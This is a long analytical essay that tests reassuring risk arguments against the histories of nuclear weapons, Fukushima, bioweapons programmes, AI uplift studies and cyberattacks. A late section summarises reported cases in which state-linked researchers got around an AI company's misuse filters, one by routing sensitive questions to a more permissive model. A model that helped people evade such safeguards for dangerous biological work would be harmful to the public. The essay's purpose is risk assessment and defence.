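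That phrase limits the figure to countries that were already mining uranium, at a time when hardly anyone had had a reason to look for it. The figure leaves out uranium in the ground elsewhere, and uranium that a government would mine whatever the expense once it wanted a bomb. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), which draws on Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn*, notes that commentators did not realise that about 40% of the world's known reserves lay inside the Soviet Union. They also overlooked how well Soviet scientists could use uranium from Germany.

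Ore was only one of Groves's reasons, and perhaps not the main one. War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives* traces his forecast that a Soviet bomb would take twenty years to a belief that Soviet industry could not support the work. In June 1948 Groves told readers of the Saturday Evening Post that Soviet engineers would need at least a decade even if America had sent them the complete blueprints. The blueprints for Oak Ridge alone, he said, would weigh more than 230 tons. The Soviet Union, whose spies had obtained a good deal of the American design, tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

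| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | 1945 | about 1965 |
| Leo Szilard | 1945 | about 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | about 1951 |
| US Office of Reports and Estimates | 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| An engineer in Look magazine | 1948 | 1954 |

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* gives the scientists' forecasts. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz were off by about two years. Bethe and Seitz had looked at several factors in each country, including its incentives, scientists, technology and access to uranium. Groves knew far more about building a bomb than almost anyone, but he was off by sixteen years. His experience had taught him how hard it was to build the first one.

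The official estimate is the most instructive. The CIA's predecessor issued it in October 1946. According to the CIA, the analysts had very little evidence but still made a fairly definite judgement, which they kept almost unchanged until the Soviet test. The earliest date in their range was only four months too late. But by 1949 American intelligence agencies regarded 1953 as the most probable date, and readers remember that date rather than the range. Houghton's dissertation on American nuclear intelligence describes the intelligence establishment as shocked.

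An ore shortage could only have delayed the Soviet bomb. Groves and the analysts at least gave dates for it, while President Truman reportedly thought the Soviets would never build one. Early American plans for containing the Soviet Union assumed that the US nuclear monopoly would last about a decade, but it lasted four years.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about six megatons, but the actual yield was fifteen, according to a caption in the 2025 reissue of Bethe's *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb*. They had treated one component of the fuel as practically inert, but it reacted in the explosion and added a great deal of energy.

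Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. *Experiment in Annihilation*, written soon afterwards, reported that radiation had poisoned several hundred people. Unfavourable winds contributed, but the safety plan was also inadequate because it assumed a yield of six megatons and the actual yield was fifteen.

The error at Bikini came from a reaction that the designers left out because they believed it didn't matter, not from a failure of the laws of physics. Konopinski's team faced the same kind of uncertainty about nitrogen and set the unknown value as high as it could plausibly go, while Bravo's designers in effect set theirs at zero. Designers need a best estimate to predict how a bomb will perform, but the people deciding where fishing boats may sail need an estimate closer to the worst case.

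Bravo's yield was 2.5 times the forecast. An error that large in the ignition report would have exceeded the safety margin at its narrowest point, a factor of 1.6, if the report had used best estimates instead of exaggerated ones. The enormous shortfall in heat would still have protected everyone. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, had warned Bethe in 1946 that nobody has enough imagination to foresee what happens when people "push far into new territory". He was worried about setting fire to the sea, which was impossible, but his warning accurately described what happened with Bravo.

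### The wave at Fukushima

Some physical arguments rely on an assumed maximum for a natural hazard. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) applied to build the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s, it assumed that a tsunami would raise the sea by no more than 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 Chilean earthquake. The company later raised its estimate to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1. The main reactor buildings stood at 10 metres, which seemed high enough.

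The estimates excluded a great tsunami from the stretch of ocean trench off Fukushima because the few centuries of good records contained none there. But in 2002 a government earthquake panel judged that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, with a chance of about 20% in thirty years. TEPCO's engineers applied this judgement in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers asked an engineering society to study the method further and built no new defences in the meantime. The company gave the figure to its regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later a wave of around 14 metres flooded the plant and cut its power, and three reactors melted down.

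Hindsight makes this look simpler than it was. The 2011 earthquake was far larger than the one assumed in the 2008 calculation, so the calculation came close to the right tsunami height partly for the wrong reason. Experts disagreed about the panel's method, and judges have since disagreed about the executives' liability. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four former executives to pay about 13 trillion yen for failing to act, but a higher court overturned the order in 2025.

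Still, a few centuries is a short record for an event that may come once in a thousand years, and geologists had already found sand that a great tsunami had carried far inland in 869. TEPCO had reason to doubt the higher figure, but that doubt did not justify treating the lower one as safe while it waited, especially when waterproofing the backup generators or moving some of them uphill would have cost far less than a sea wall.

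### Nuclear terrorism

No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear explosive. Some analysts always expected this, and their dismissal has held so far.

The political scientist John Mueller made the best-known case in *Atomic Obsession* (2010). He listed twenty barriers that a group would have to overcome, from obtaining the material to delivering a working weapon without anyone giving the plot away. He calculated that a group with an even chance at each barrier would succeed less than once in a million attempts. Mueller also thinks exaggerated fear does damage, and cites the invasion of Iraq.

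Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, published a model in 2006 that gave a very different number, a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. He used illustrative values for how many groups might try, how often, and how likely they were to succeed at each of a few main stages. Bunn stressed that these values were uncertain and used the model mainly to see which precautions would reduce the risk most.

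Mueller's calculation gives a group even odds at every barrier, although a group that had already stolen material without being caught would probably do better at the rest. Bunn's figure is also unreliable, because it depends on how many capable groups are trying, which nobody outside them knows. They disagree less about physics. Both think a group would find it extremely hard to get weapons-usable material, which only states have produced. Bunn points to roughly twenty cases in which authorities seized stolen material, and worries about thefts that nobody detected. Mueller replies, in effect, that a group with some of the material would still be far from having a bomb.

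In the mid-1960s, the Livermore laboratory ran the Nth Country Experiment, in which it hired a few young physicists with recent doctorates and no secret knowledge of weapons to design a nuclear explosive from public information. After about three years, they had a design that the laboratory's weapons experts judged workable. The need for secret knowledge was therefore a weak barrier to a small, well-trained team with time and support. The experiment didn't test Mueller's other barriers, because the physicists didn't have to obtain material, build anything or hide from the police. It also provides little evidence about people without doctoral training in physics.

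The absence of an attack since 2006 supports Mueller's estimate over Bunn's, but only slightly. A decade without an attack had a 71% chance if Bunn was right that the risk was 29%, and was practically certain if Mueller was right. Someone who thought the two estimates equally credible in 2006 should therefore have given Bunn's about a 42% chance of being right by 2016, and Mueller's 58%. A second decade without an attack lowers the figure for Bunn to about a third.

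Meanwhile, governments made nuclear material harder to get. Since the 1990s, about thirty countries have given up all their highly enriched uranium, and others have improved their guards and locks. Mueller may have been right that terrorists would fail anyway, but because governments kept guarding the material, we can't tell from the record what would have happened if they had stopped. The argument supports spending less on unlikely versions of the threat, but not leaving the material unguarded.

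### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who receives an argument of the form "physics forbids it" or "they could never get enough" can test it without being a physicist, by asking its author:

1. Is the obstacle a law or a shortage? If it is a shortage, who counted, when, and at what price? A survey of working mines is a poor guide to what a determined government could dig up.
2. Does the law rule out the outcome, or only the method that people have tried so far? An author who can't say which other methods the law excludes has probably tested just one.
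3. What did the calculation leave out, and what value did it give to things nobody had measured? Setting an unknown to zero is an assumption, and in a safety argument it needs a defence.
4. How wide is the margin at its narrowest, and how wrong have similar calculations been before? A factor of a hundred million will survive almost any mistake in the arithmetic. A factor of two may not survive one forgotten reaction.
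5. If the argument relies on a natural maximum, how long is the record behind it compared with the time between the events it is meant to exclude?
6. What would have to change for the conclusion to fail? Twenty times the deuterium in the sea is a reassuring answer. "Slightly larger bombs" would not be.
7. Which measurement would settle the most doubt, and can someone make it before the decision? If not, the people deciding should know that they are relying on an extrapolation.
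8. Would the obstacle remain if everyone stopped maintaining it? Nitrogen needs no guards, but stored uranium does.

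## Arguments from missing skill, tested on the biosecurity record

Many biosecurity specialists argue that an amateur, or even a well-funded group, would fail to make a biological weapon that kills large numbers of people, because laboratory skill takes years of practice and, unlike uranium, can't be stolen. They point out that hardly anyone has managed it, even though the science is in libraries and much of the equipment is on sale.

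This argument relies on people lacking a skill that the catastrophe requires. It is harder to check than an argument about uranium, because nobody can survey the world for skill as Groves's officials surveyed it for mines. It also goes out of date more easily, because people can learn the skill.

### Tacit knowledge

The scholars Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel have made the argument from missing skill most fully, drawing largely on studies of the American and Soviet weapons programmes. They emphasise *tacit knowledge*, hands-on skill that is hard to write down.

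*Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. The first is knowledge people could write down but don't, because they forget, can't be bothered or prefer to keep it to themselves. The second is physical skill, like riding a bicycle, which a learner has to practise. The third belongs to a team whose members know different things and have learned to work together, so no one member could pass it on. An amateur biology group in Manchester needed physical skill to move tiny amounts of liquid with a pipette, and its more experienced members said they had taken weeks to get the technique right.

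In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives a much larger example. Soviet scientists designed an anthrax weapon at an institute in Russia and sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not make the weapon from these. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only after some of the designers came to work beside them, and then needed three years of testing to adapt the method to local conditions. The factory took five years to produce the weapon, and its version differed from the original.

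She concludes that a novice can't tell when an AI model's instructions contain a serious mistake, and would have to adapt even correct instructions to a particular room and equipment. She also argues that growing a dangerous organism is only an early stage, and that each later stage needs different skills and an organisation that can combine them. In a podcast from George Mason University (2024), she adds that new tools, including AI, create problems that take new expertise to solve. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, accepts that AI could help someone develop biological weapons but calls the possibility "distant".

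Stepnogorsk did eventually produce the weapon, though. The Soviet state had money, patience and access to the original designers, so missing skill delayed it by a few years. Missing skill is a stronger reason to rule out the pathway for people who have none of these.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that grew out of a yoga studio, had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten the apocalypse. Much of what outsiders know about the cult's biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), which draws on interviews with members, some of them on death row.

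The cult Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. In 1990 it made perhaps 450 tonnes of liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin, and sprayed large amounts of it at sites including the area around Japan's parliament. Mice given the liquid did not get sick, and neither did a cult member who nearly drowned in a tank of it. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax bacteria, but it used a vaccine strain. Neither effort is known to have harmed anyone. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

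The cult's chemists killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000 in their 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, according to Fox News' *Study*. The chemical and biological programmes shared a leader and a source of money, so incompetence at the top can't fully explain why only the chemical one killed people. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, offered an explanation in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology but had little practical experience with bacteria.

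Aum Shinrikyo is the best single case for the missing-skill argument, but lack of skill may not be the only reason it failed. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek thinks the most likely explanation for both failures is that the cult never had a strain that could hurt anyone. It had avoided legitimate suppliers, apparently for fear that the police would trace the purchase. Aum is therefore evidence that controls on dangerous organisms help, as well as evidence that the organisms are hard to handle. The police also disrupted the programme without knowing it existed. When they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities and did not resume biological work in earnest until 1992.

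Bleek also calls the failure overdetermined, because if Aum had overcome one obstacle, it would probably have failed at the next. This is less reassuring if the obstacles shared a cause. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, blames part of the failure on the cult's paranoid and fantasy-prone atmosphere, which made sound scientific judgement difficult. A calmer group with the same money might have overcome several obstacles that Aum did not. Danzig's team also concluded from the sarin programme that a bungling group can succeed if it has enough time for trial and error.

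### Brent and McKelvey's reply

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (final version, RAND, December 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that specialists have greatly overstated the importance of tacit knowledge. They say safety assessments that rely on it as a barrier create a false sense of security.

Brent and McKelvey begin with Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a large bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training, but he learned what he needed from the internet, solved problems as they came up and kept notes. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary from the University of Virginia, reports that Brent and McKelvey think his chemistry was more complicated than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. They then break technical success into elements that a person or a model can describe in words, and point to earlier efforts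 to document how laboratories produce viruses. They also held conversations with three AI models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for reconstructing poliovirus.

Breivik is a good counterexample to the claim that difficult technical work always needs a teacher. His case is weaker evidence about biology, because he worked with chemicals, and Danzig thought recipes were enough for chemical work. He is also famous because he succeeded, and nobody has a list of the people who tried to build a bomb from internet instructions and failed.

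The conversations show that the models could produce correct text and that experts could recognise it as correct, but nobody had to carry out the instructions in a laboratory. Unlike the documents sent to Stepnogorsk, however, a model can answer questions, so a user who gets stuck can describe what went wrong and ask what to try next. Those models were also two years old by late 2026, and current ones are much more capable.

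Some of the disagreement is about what counts as tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey count knowledge as tacit only if people can't easily articulate it, so anything a model can explain stops being tacit. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects that this narrow definition leaves out bodily skill and what teams know collectively. Both sides could agree that models can supply knowledge people had merely failed to write down. They would still disagree about how much of the difficulty remains after that, which is what an analyst needs to know.

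### What the studies of AI measured

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public evidence on whether language models help people plan a biological attack and found only four studies. The first used small groups of students and had no comparison group, so it could not show that a model was more useful than a search engine. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 compared models with the internet alone, and neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not give enough detail for readers to judge the claim. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all but the first study.

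Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They criticised the studies for covering only information and planning, when an attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. They recommended studying the whole chain of steps, a recommendation close to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's. They added that it would be "irresponsible" to read their findings as a dismissal of the danger.

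Their caution was justified, because a study with 45 participants could easily miss a real effect. And if the studies didn't measure bench work, they can't show whether models help with it. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), a review written for governments, the evidence is so thin because governments and companies keep secret much of what they know about attackers and the difficulties attackers face, and because the law often forbids the most direct tests.

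### Telling the two views apart

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* puts the disagreement simply. If finding information is the hard part, AI changes a great deal, and if the hard part is physical work that depends on feel and practice, AI changes much less for now. Researchers can test this with harmless organisms, and the research group Active Site has already run a laboratory trial with novices. The two views lead to different expectations about several possible observations:

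| Observation | If practice and teamwork are the main barrier | If words can carry most of the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Novices do harmless laboratory tasks, some with a model's help | Their plans improve much more than their results | Their results improve too |
| A competent team copies another laboratory's difficult method from documents and a model, without meeting its inventors | The team stalls until someone visits | The team succeeds nearly as fast as it would with a visit |
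| A model gives novices a wrong instruction | They don't notice, or can't recover | They notice when the work fails, and the model helps them fix it |
| Novices practise for six months with a model as their only teacher | They stay far behind people with a human teacher | They nearly catch up |

The second test matters most for organised groups, and Stepnogorsk makes it interesting. Most people who study novices would never think to run it.

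High scores on written biology tests don't help decide between the views, because both sides expect models to be good at written tests. The rarity of attacks doesn't help much either. As Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Those graduates have far more skill than an amateur and almost none of them has attacked anyone, so the rarity of attacks may mainly reflect how seldom skilled people want to carry one out.

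This possibility makes the spread of skill more worrying. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials that an attack would need. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a million would carry out such an attack if able to, and that being able has nothing to do with being willing. The expected number of people who are both is:

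30,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.03

If better tools and teaching gave 3 million people the same ability, the expected number would be 3, even though nobody had become more violent.

### Sverdlovsk and the hidden Soviet programme

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biological facility, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at the facility, but some Western scientists found the Soviet account credible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the United States to give up biological weapons. Soviet doctors presented the meat story to American audiences in 1988, and it seemed plausible because livestock in the region did get anthrax and people can catch it from meat.

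In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin said the military had been responsible. Meselson then took a team to the city and worked out where the victims had been on one working day in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility, and sheep and cattle had died farther along the same line. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples, which showed that victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team published its map in 1994.

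Until then, nearly all the detailed evidence for the meat story had come from the government under suspicion. That government would have told the story if it was true, but would also have had every reason to tell it to hide a weapons accident, so the story's likelihood ratio was close to 1. Data on the victims' whereabouts could settle the matter because the two explanations predicted different geographic patterns, but outsiders could not collect it for thirteen years. Someone in 1988 could have given these reasons for keeping an open mind.

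The outbreak was also a clue to a larger weapons programme. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, and soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that did secret weapons research. Western governments had little idea of the programme's size until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. It employed tens of thousands of people. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it thought they had little military use, and American officials could easily assume that their Soviet counterparts had reached the same view.

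Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that the Soviet programme shows how hard the work was, but it also shows how badly outsiders can misjudge what a state has already achieved. An analyst who relies on missing skill needs a way to find out who has the skill. For about fifteen years, Western governments had no way to do this for the Soviet programme, the world's largest employer of people with that skill.

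### Viruses from manufactured DNA

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's team at Stony Brook in New York announced that it had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. The work took about three years. The next year, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute took about two weeks to build a virus that infects only bacteria and has a genome roughly three-quarters as long.

Some commentators took the poliovirus paper for a recipe that terrorists could follow. Jefferson and colleagues recount that Vogel interviewed the researchers and found that one essential step depended on hands-on skill that the published method did not mention. They also listed other obstacles in 2014: suppliers struggled to make long pieces of DNA, prices had barely fallen since 2008, and joining short pieces into a long genome took considerable expertise. However, a 2007 report funded by the Venter institute had suggested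 that within ten years it might be easier to make almost any dangerous virus than to obtain it another way.

By 2016 a small Canadian team had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox with a genome nearly thirty times as long as poliovirus's. The work took about six months and cost around $100,000, which surprised many people who had expected smallpox's absence from nature to be a lasting protection. Jefferson and colleagues described real obstacles, but specialists overcame them within about two years.

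The horsepox synthesis didn't refute the skeptics' main claim, which was about amateurs. David Evans, who led the Canadian team, had worked on poxviruses for decades. A report for the World Health Organization said the work had not needed exceptional knowledge or skill, but people who have a skill are poor judges of how hard it is for others. Groves had made the opposite mistake about the atomic bomb, overestimating how hard it would be for others to build.

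### A fear that shrank

Biologists have also overestimated risks. In 1974, soon after they learned to move genes between organisms, some leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss the risks. They worried that a common gut bacterium carrying foreign genes might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer or some new disease. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict rules the following year.

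Researchers then tested the pathway. In Britain, volunteers swallowed the laboratory strain of the bacterium, and it died out in their guts within days. In the United States, government scientists put the complete DNA of a mouse virus into the bacterium and gave the modified bacteria to mice. The mice were extremely sensitive to the virus, so an infection would have been easy to detect, but live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect them. Critics fairly objected that one virus could not represent every gene that someone might want to move. Laboratories also went years without a known case of illness caused by the foreign genes. The US government loosened its rules in stages from the end of 1978 and soon exempted most experiments.

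Scientists retired this concern well. They named a mechanism, kept precautions in place while they looked for it, chose tests that would probably have found it, and relaxed the rules gradually. The handling of BSE included almost none of these steps.

The finding was about accidents with a weakened bacterium, and the West was right to relax about that pathway. But the Asilomar organisers had deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, and during those same years Biopreparat was starting to use the new techniques to develop them.

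### Five cases involving skilled users

Studies of AI and biological weapons have focused mostly on novices, because novices have the most skill to gain. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which practising scientists had used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons development. Several of these scientists belonged to state-supported research programmes.

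One case began with a blocked request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to work at a military research institute on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade the immune system better. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later added a feature that sent sensitive questions to a competitor's more permissive model. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters restricted this researcher to its weakest models, which the company judged to have given mostly clerical help. In a third, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had a recent model draft an entire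 grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The draft included the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins. Anthropic's filters mostly let that work through, because the company had built them to keep novices away from known weapons.

These users already had much of what Aum lacked, including training, colleagues and, in some cases, probably the viruses. An argument that novices will fail at the bench gives no reason to expect these users to fail. A busy scientist may instead lack time to read the literature, analyse data or write a proposal, all of which a language model does well. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that experts are better placed than novices to judge and use a model's advice, although they would still have to check it in the laboratory. Brent and McKelvey likewise complained, in an earlier version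 of their paper from June 2025, that safety tests overlook the help models give to people who are already skilled. Both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge therefore have reason to worry about experts.

It is also harder to judge a skilled user's intent. Anthropic compares these cases with Biopreparat, where most of the researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist in such a programme could ask a model a question in good faith, and neither the scientist nor the company would know that the answer would help build a weapon.

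Anthropic does not claim that the researchers in any of the five cases intended harm or report that anyone built a weapon, and all five projects had plausible peaceful uses. It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers get around its controls, and says they are not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. The cases also don't show how much Claude sped up the science, since nobody knows how the same people would have done without it. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had, so they can't be used to estimate how common such use is. A broader search found about 35 research efforts over 30 days among users linked to adversarial state institutions, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its interpretation. According to the New York Times' *Anthropic says it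 blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, it withheld them partly because it was uncertain about the researchers' aims.

The cases do weaken the reassurance that AI models can't help skilled users. Anthropic says tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models. In 2027, a claim that rules out novices may still be sound, but there is very little evidence for ruling out skilled users.

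### How a skill barrier erodes

In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye and their colleagues described synthetic biology as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". People in the field wanted to make biology as predictable as engineering. Jefferson and colleagues pointed out that the field looks more frightening the more seriously someone takes its promoters' promises, so optimists and pessimists can both exaggerate how easy the work has become.

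A kit can replace some unwritten knowledge. The manufacturer measures the ingredients, tests the combination and prints instructions that work for most customers, who no longer need to know why they work. Kits help little with a task that nobody has standardised. Students in an international synthetic biology competition found that many supposedly standard parts didn't work reliably. One student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't time.

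Commercial services go further, since a customer can buy the result without learning the skill. Scientists at Jefferson and colleagues' workshop compared synthetic biology to aeronautics, where standard parts have not enabled members of the public to build an airliner, but people can still fly by buying a ticket. The supplier of a service can, however, check who the customer is and refuse the order. The pathway then stays closed only while suppliers keep checking, and an analyst who still attributes its closure to missing skill will not notice if they stop.

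A robot that moves liquids precisely can replace the manual skill that the Manchester amateurs needed weeks to practise, although someone still has to program it, maintain it and notice when it goes wrong. Language models may take over some of the programming. Vogel mentions a concern that automated laboratories, which customers control remotely, could one day produce weapons on demand. This is so far a concern about the future, and the laboratories' operators can also monitor what customers order.

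Teaching may matter more than any of these. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* suggests looking beyond on-screen instructions, the focus of most of the argument about chatbots, to AI-assisted training that links digital instruction with physical work. A system that could watch a learner's hands through a camera and correct mistakes would teach physical skills, which written instructions have never taught well. It would also be useful to legitimate biology students, so people will probably build it.

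A group can get past a skill barrier by recruiting someone who already has the skill. Aum tried this but chose a virologist for work with bacteria. Stepnogorsk recruited people with the right skills and produced its weapon. If tacit knowledge is held by people and teams, a group that hires the right team acquires years of practice at once, and studies of novices would not reveal that risk. Governments understood this when the Soviet Union collapsed and thousands of weapons scientists stopped getting paid. From 1994, an international centre in Moscow, funded mainly by the United States, the European Union and Japan, gave them grants for civilian research so that they would have less reason to sell what they knew.

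## Arguments from stronger defences, tested on the cybersecurity record

An attacker with the materials and the skill can still fail if the defences stay ahead. Computer security is a good test of this argument from defender advantage, because people attack computers every day and many attacks become public.

### Why defenders might win, and why they might not

Software companies can search a product for flaws before they sell it and fix some of them before intruders have anything to attack. They can also patch centrally, with one team writing a fix that millions of devices install overnight. In December 2026, for example, Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that about 70% of British internet traffic already has encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and that people whose devices update automatically will get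 it without doing anything (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

But a fix protects only the machines that install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released one for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later a worm called WannaCry used that flaw to lock computers around the world, and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Most of the infected NHS machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported, but nobody had installed the fix. Organisations often have understandable reasons for delaying. A hospital scanner may depend on old software that its manufacturer never updates, and a factory may not be able to halt production to install a fix.

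Defenders also have to protect many machines, and an intruder may need to get into only one. If a company has 1,000 computers and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being open to attack, the chance that at least one is open is about 63%.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with outdated security, observes that there are more flaws than attackers can exploit. Some badly protected organisations may therefore have escaped so far because skilled intruders were scarce and busy elsewhere, and AI could end that scarcity. In November 2026 the NCSC warned, in *Cyber chief*, that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that finds and exploits old weaknesses.

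The claim that "defenders will stay ahead" needs as much rewriting as "terrorists could never start a pandemic". In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn doubts that anyone can usefully define a single balance between attack and defence. People use the phrase to mean how often attacks happen, how much damage they do, or how difficult they are. Defences might also be improving in all three respects at a bank but not at a small water company.

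### What happens when both sides invest more

Scholars of war use the term *offence-defence balance* for the relative ease of attacking and defending. A common measure is how much an attacker has to spend to overcome a given amount of defence. If it takes $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this ratio can change as both sides spend more, although it is often treated as constant. In some kinds of conflict, they argue, more investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

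They compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall does little good if attackers can go around it, so the second half is worth much more than the first.

Their cybersecurity model applies the same idea to *zero days*, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. It assumes that a system has a fixed number of flaws and that each side finds them at random:

expected zero days = flaws the attacker finds × share of flaws the defender has missed

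The table below works this out for a system with 100 flaws and two sides that search equally hard. The last column, which is not part of their result, gives the number of flaws both sides find.

| Flaws each side finds | Only the attacker knows | Both sides know |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 | 49 |
| 90 | 9 | 81 |

When each side finds only 10 flaws, the defender's search removes just one of the attacker's. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that searching for flaws does defenders little good for this reason, and the model supports his argument when both sides find few flaws. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, further searching by both reduces the number that only the attacker has found.

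In the model, better search tools have the same effect as more effort, so AI could help attackers for a while and then help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that if both sides used similar tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. But companies write new code all the time, and the basic model leaves out the new flaws this creates. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win decisively only if they can find most of their flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

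The model also treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, which WannaCry shows is optimistic. In the bottom row of the table, the attacker has nine secret flaws but also knows 81 others that still work on any machine without the fix. Against a hospital that never updates its computers, the attacker therefore has 90 usable flaws, and more searching by both sides makes the hospital less safe. The model's favourable result applies to organisations that patch quickly.

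### "Completely theoretical"

In the 1990s, the Boston hacker group L0pht put a quotation from Microsoft on its website, "That vulnerability is completely theoretical." Underneath, it added its own slogan, "Making the theoretical practical since 1992."

A flaw is theoretical here if someone has shown that it exists but nobody has shown how to exploit it. The term describes what people have done so far, so a company that uses it as a reason not to fix the flaw is predicting that nobody will work out how to exploit it.

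One such flaw was in MD5, a formula that computers used to check that a file or a digital certificate was genuine. In 1996 a German cryptographer found a weakness in it and recommended replacing it. Chinese researchers broke it in 2004, but many companies kept using it because the break seemed to have few practical consequences. In December 2008 an international team forged a certificate that web browsers would have trusted. Microsoft then told customers that the forgery did not significantly increase their risk, because the team had not published the mathematics an attacker would need.

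In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It had used a forged certificate to pass as a genuine Microsoft update. Cryptographers who studied the forgery concluded that its makers had devised their own method. Microsoft's reassurance had depended on nobody else being able to do the mathematics, which is an argument from missing skill. That argument was probably sound for ordinary criminals, but not for a state with its own cryptographers.

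### Isolated machines before Stuxnet

People who ran power stations and factories had a simpler reason not to worry about hackers. They said the computers controlling their machinery were not connected to the internet, so an intruder had no way in.

In June 2010 a security company in Belarus discovered the program later named Stuxnet, which had been sabotaging centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control computers were not on the internet, so people had apparently carried the program in on portable drives or laptops, probably without knowing. Stuxnet is thought to have wrecked about a thousand centrifuges. Garfinkel and Dafoe, who attribute it to the United States and Israel, note that it used four zero days in Windows.

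Isolation did not protect Natanz, even though the plant seems to have been isolated. Most other places that claimed to be isolated were not. In 2011 Sean McGurk, an official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that his department had inspected hundreds of private sites and never found a control network fully separate from the company's office network. On average, the inspectors found eleven direct connections between the two.

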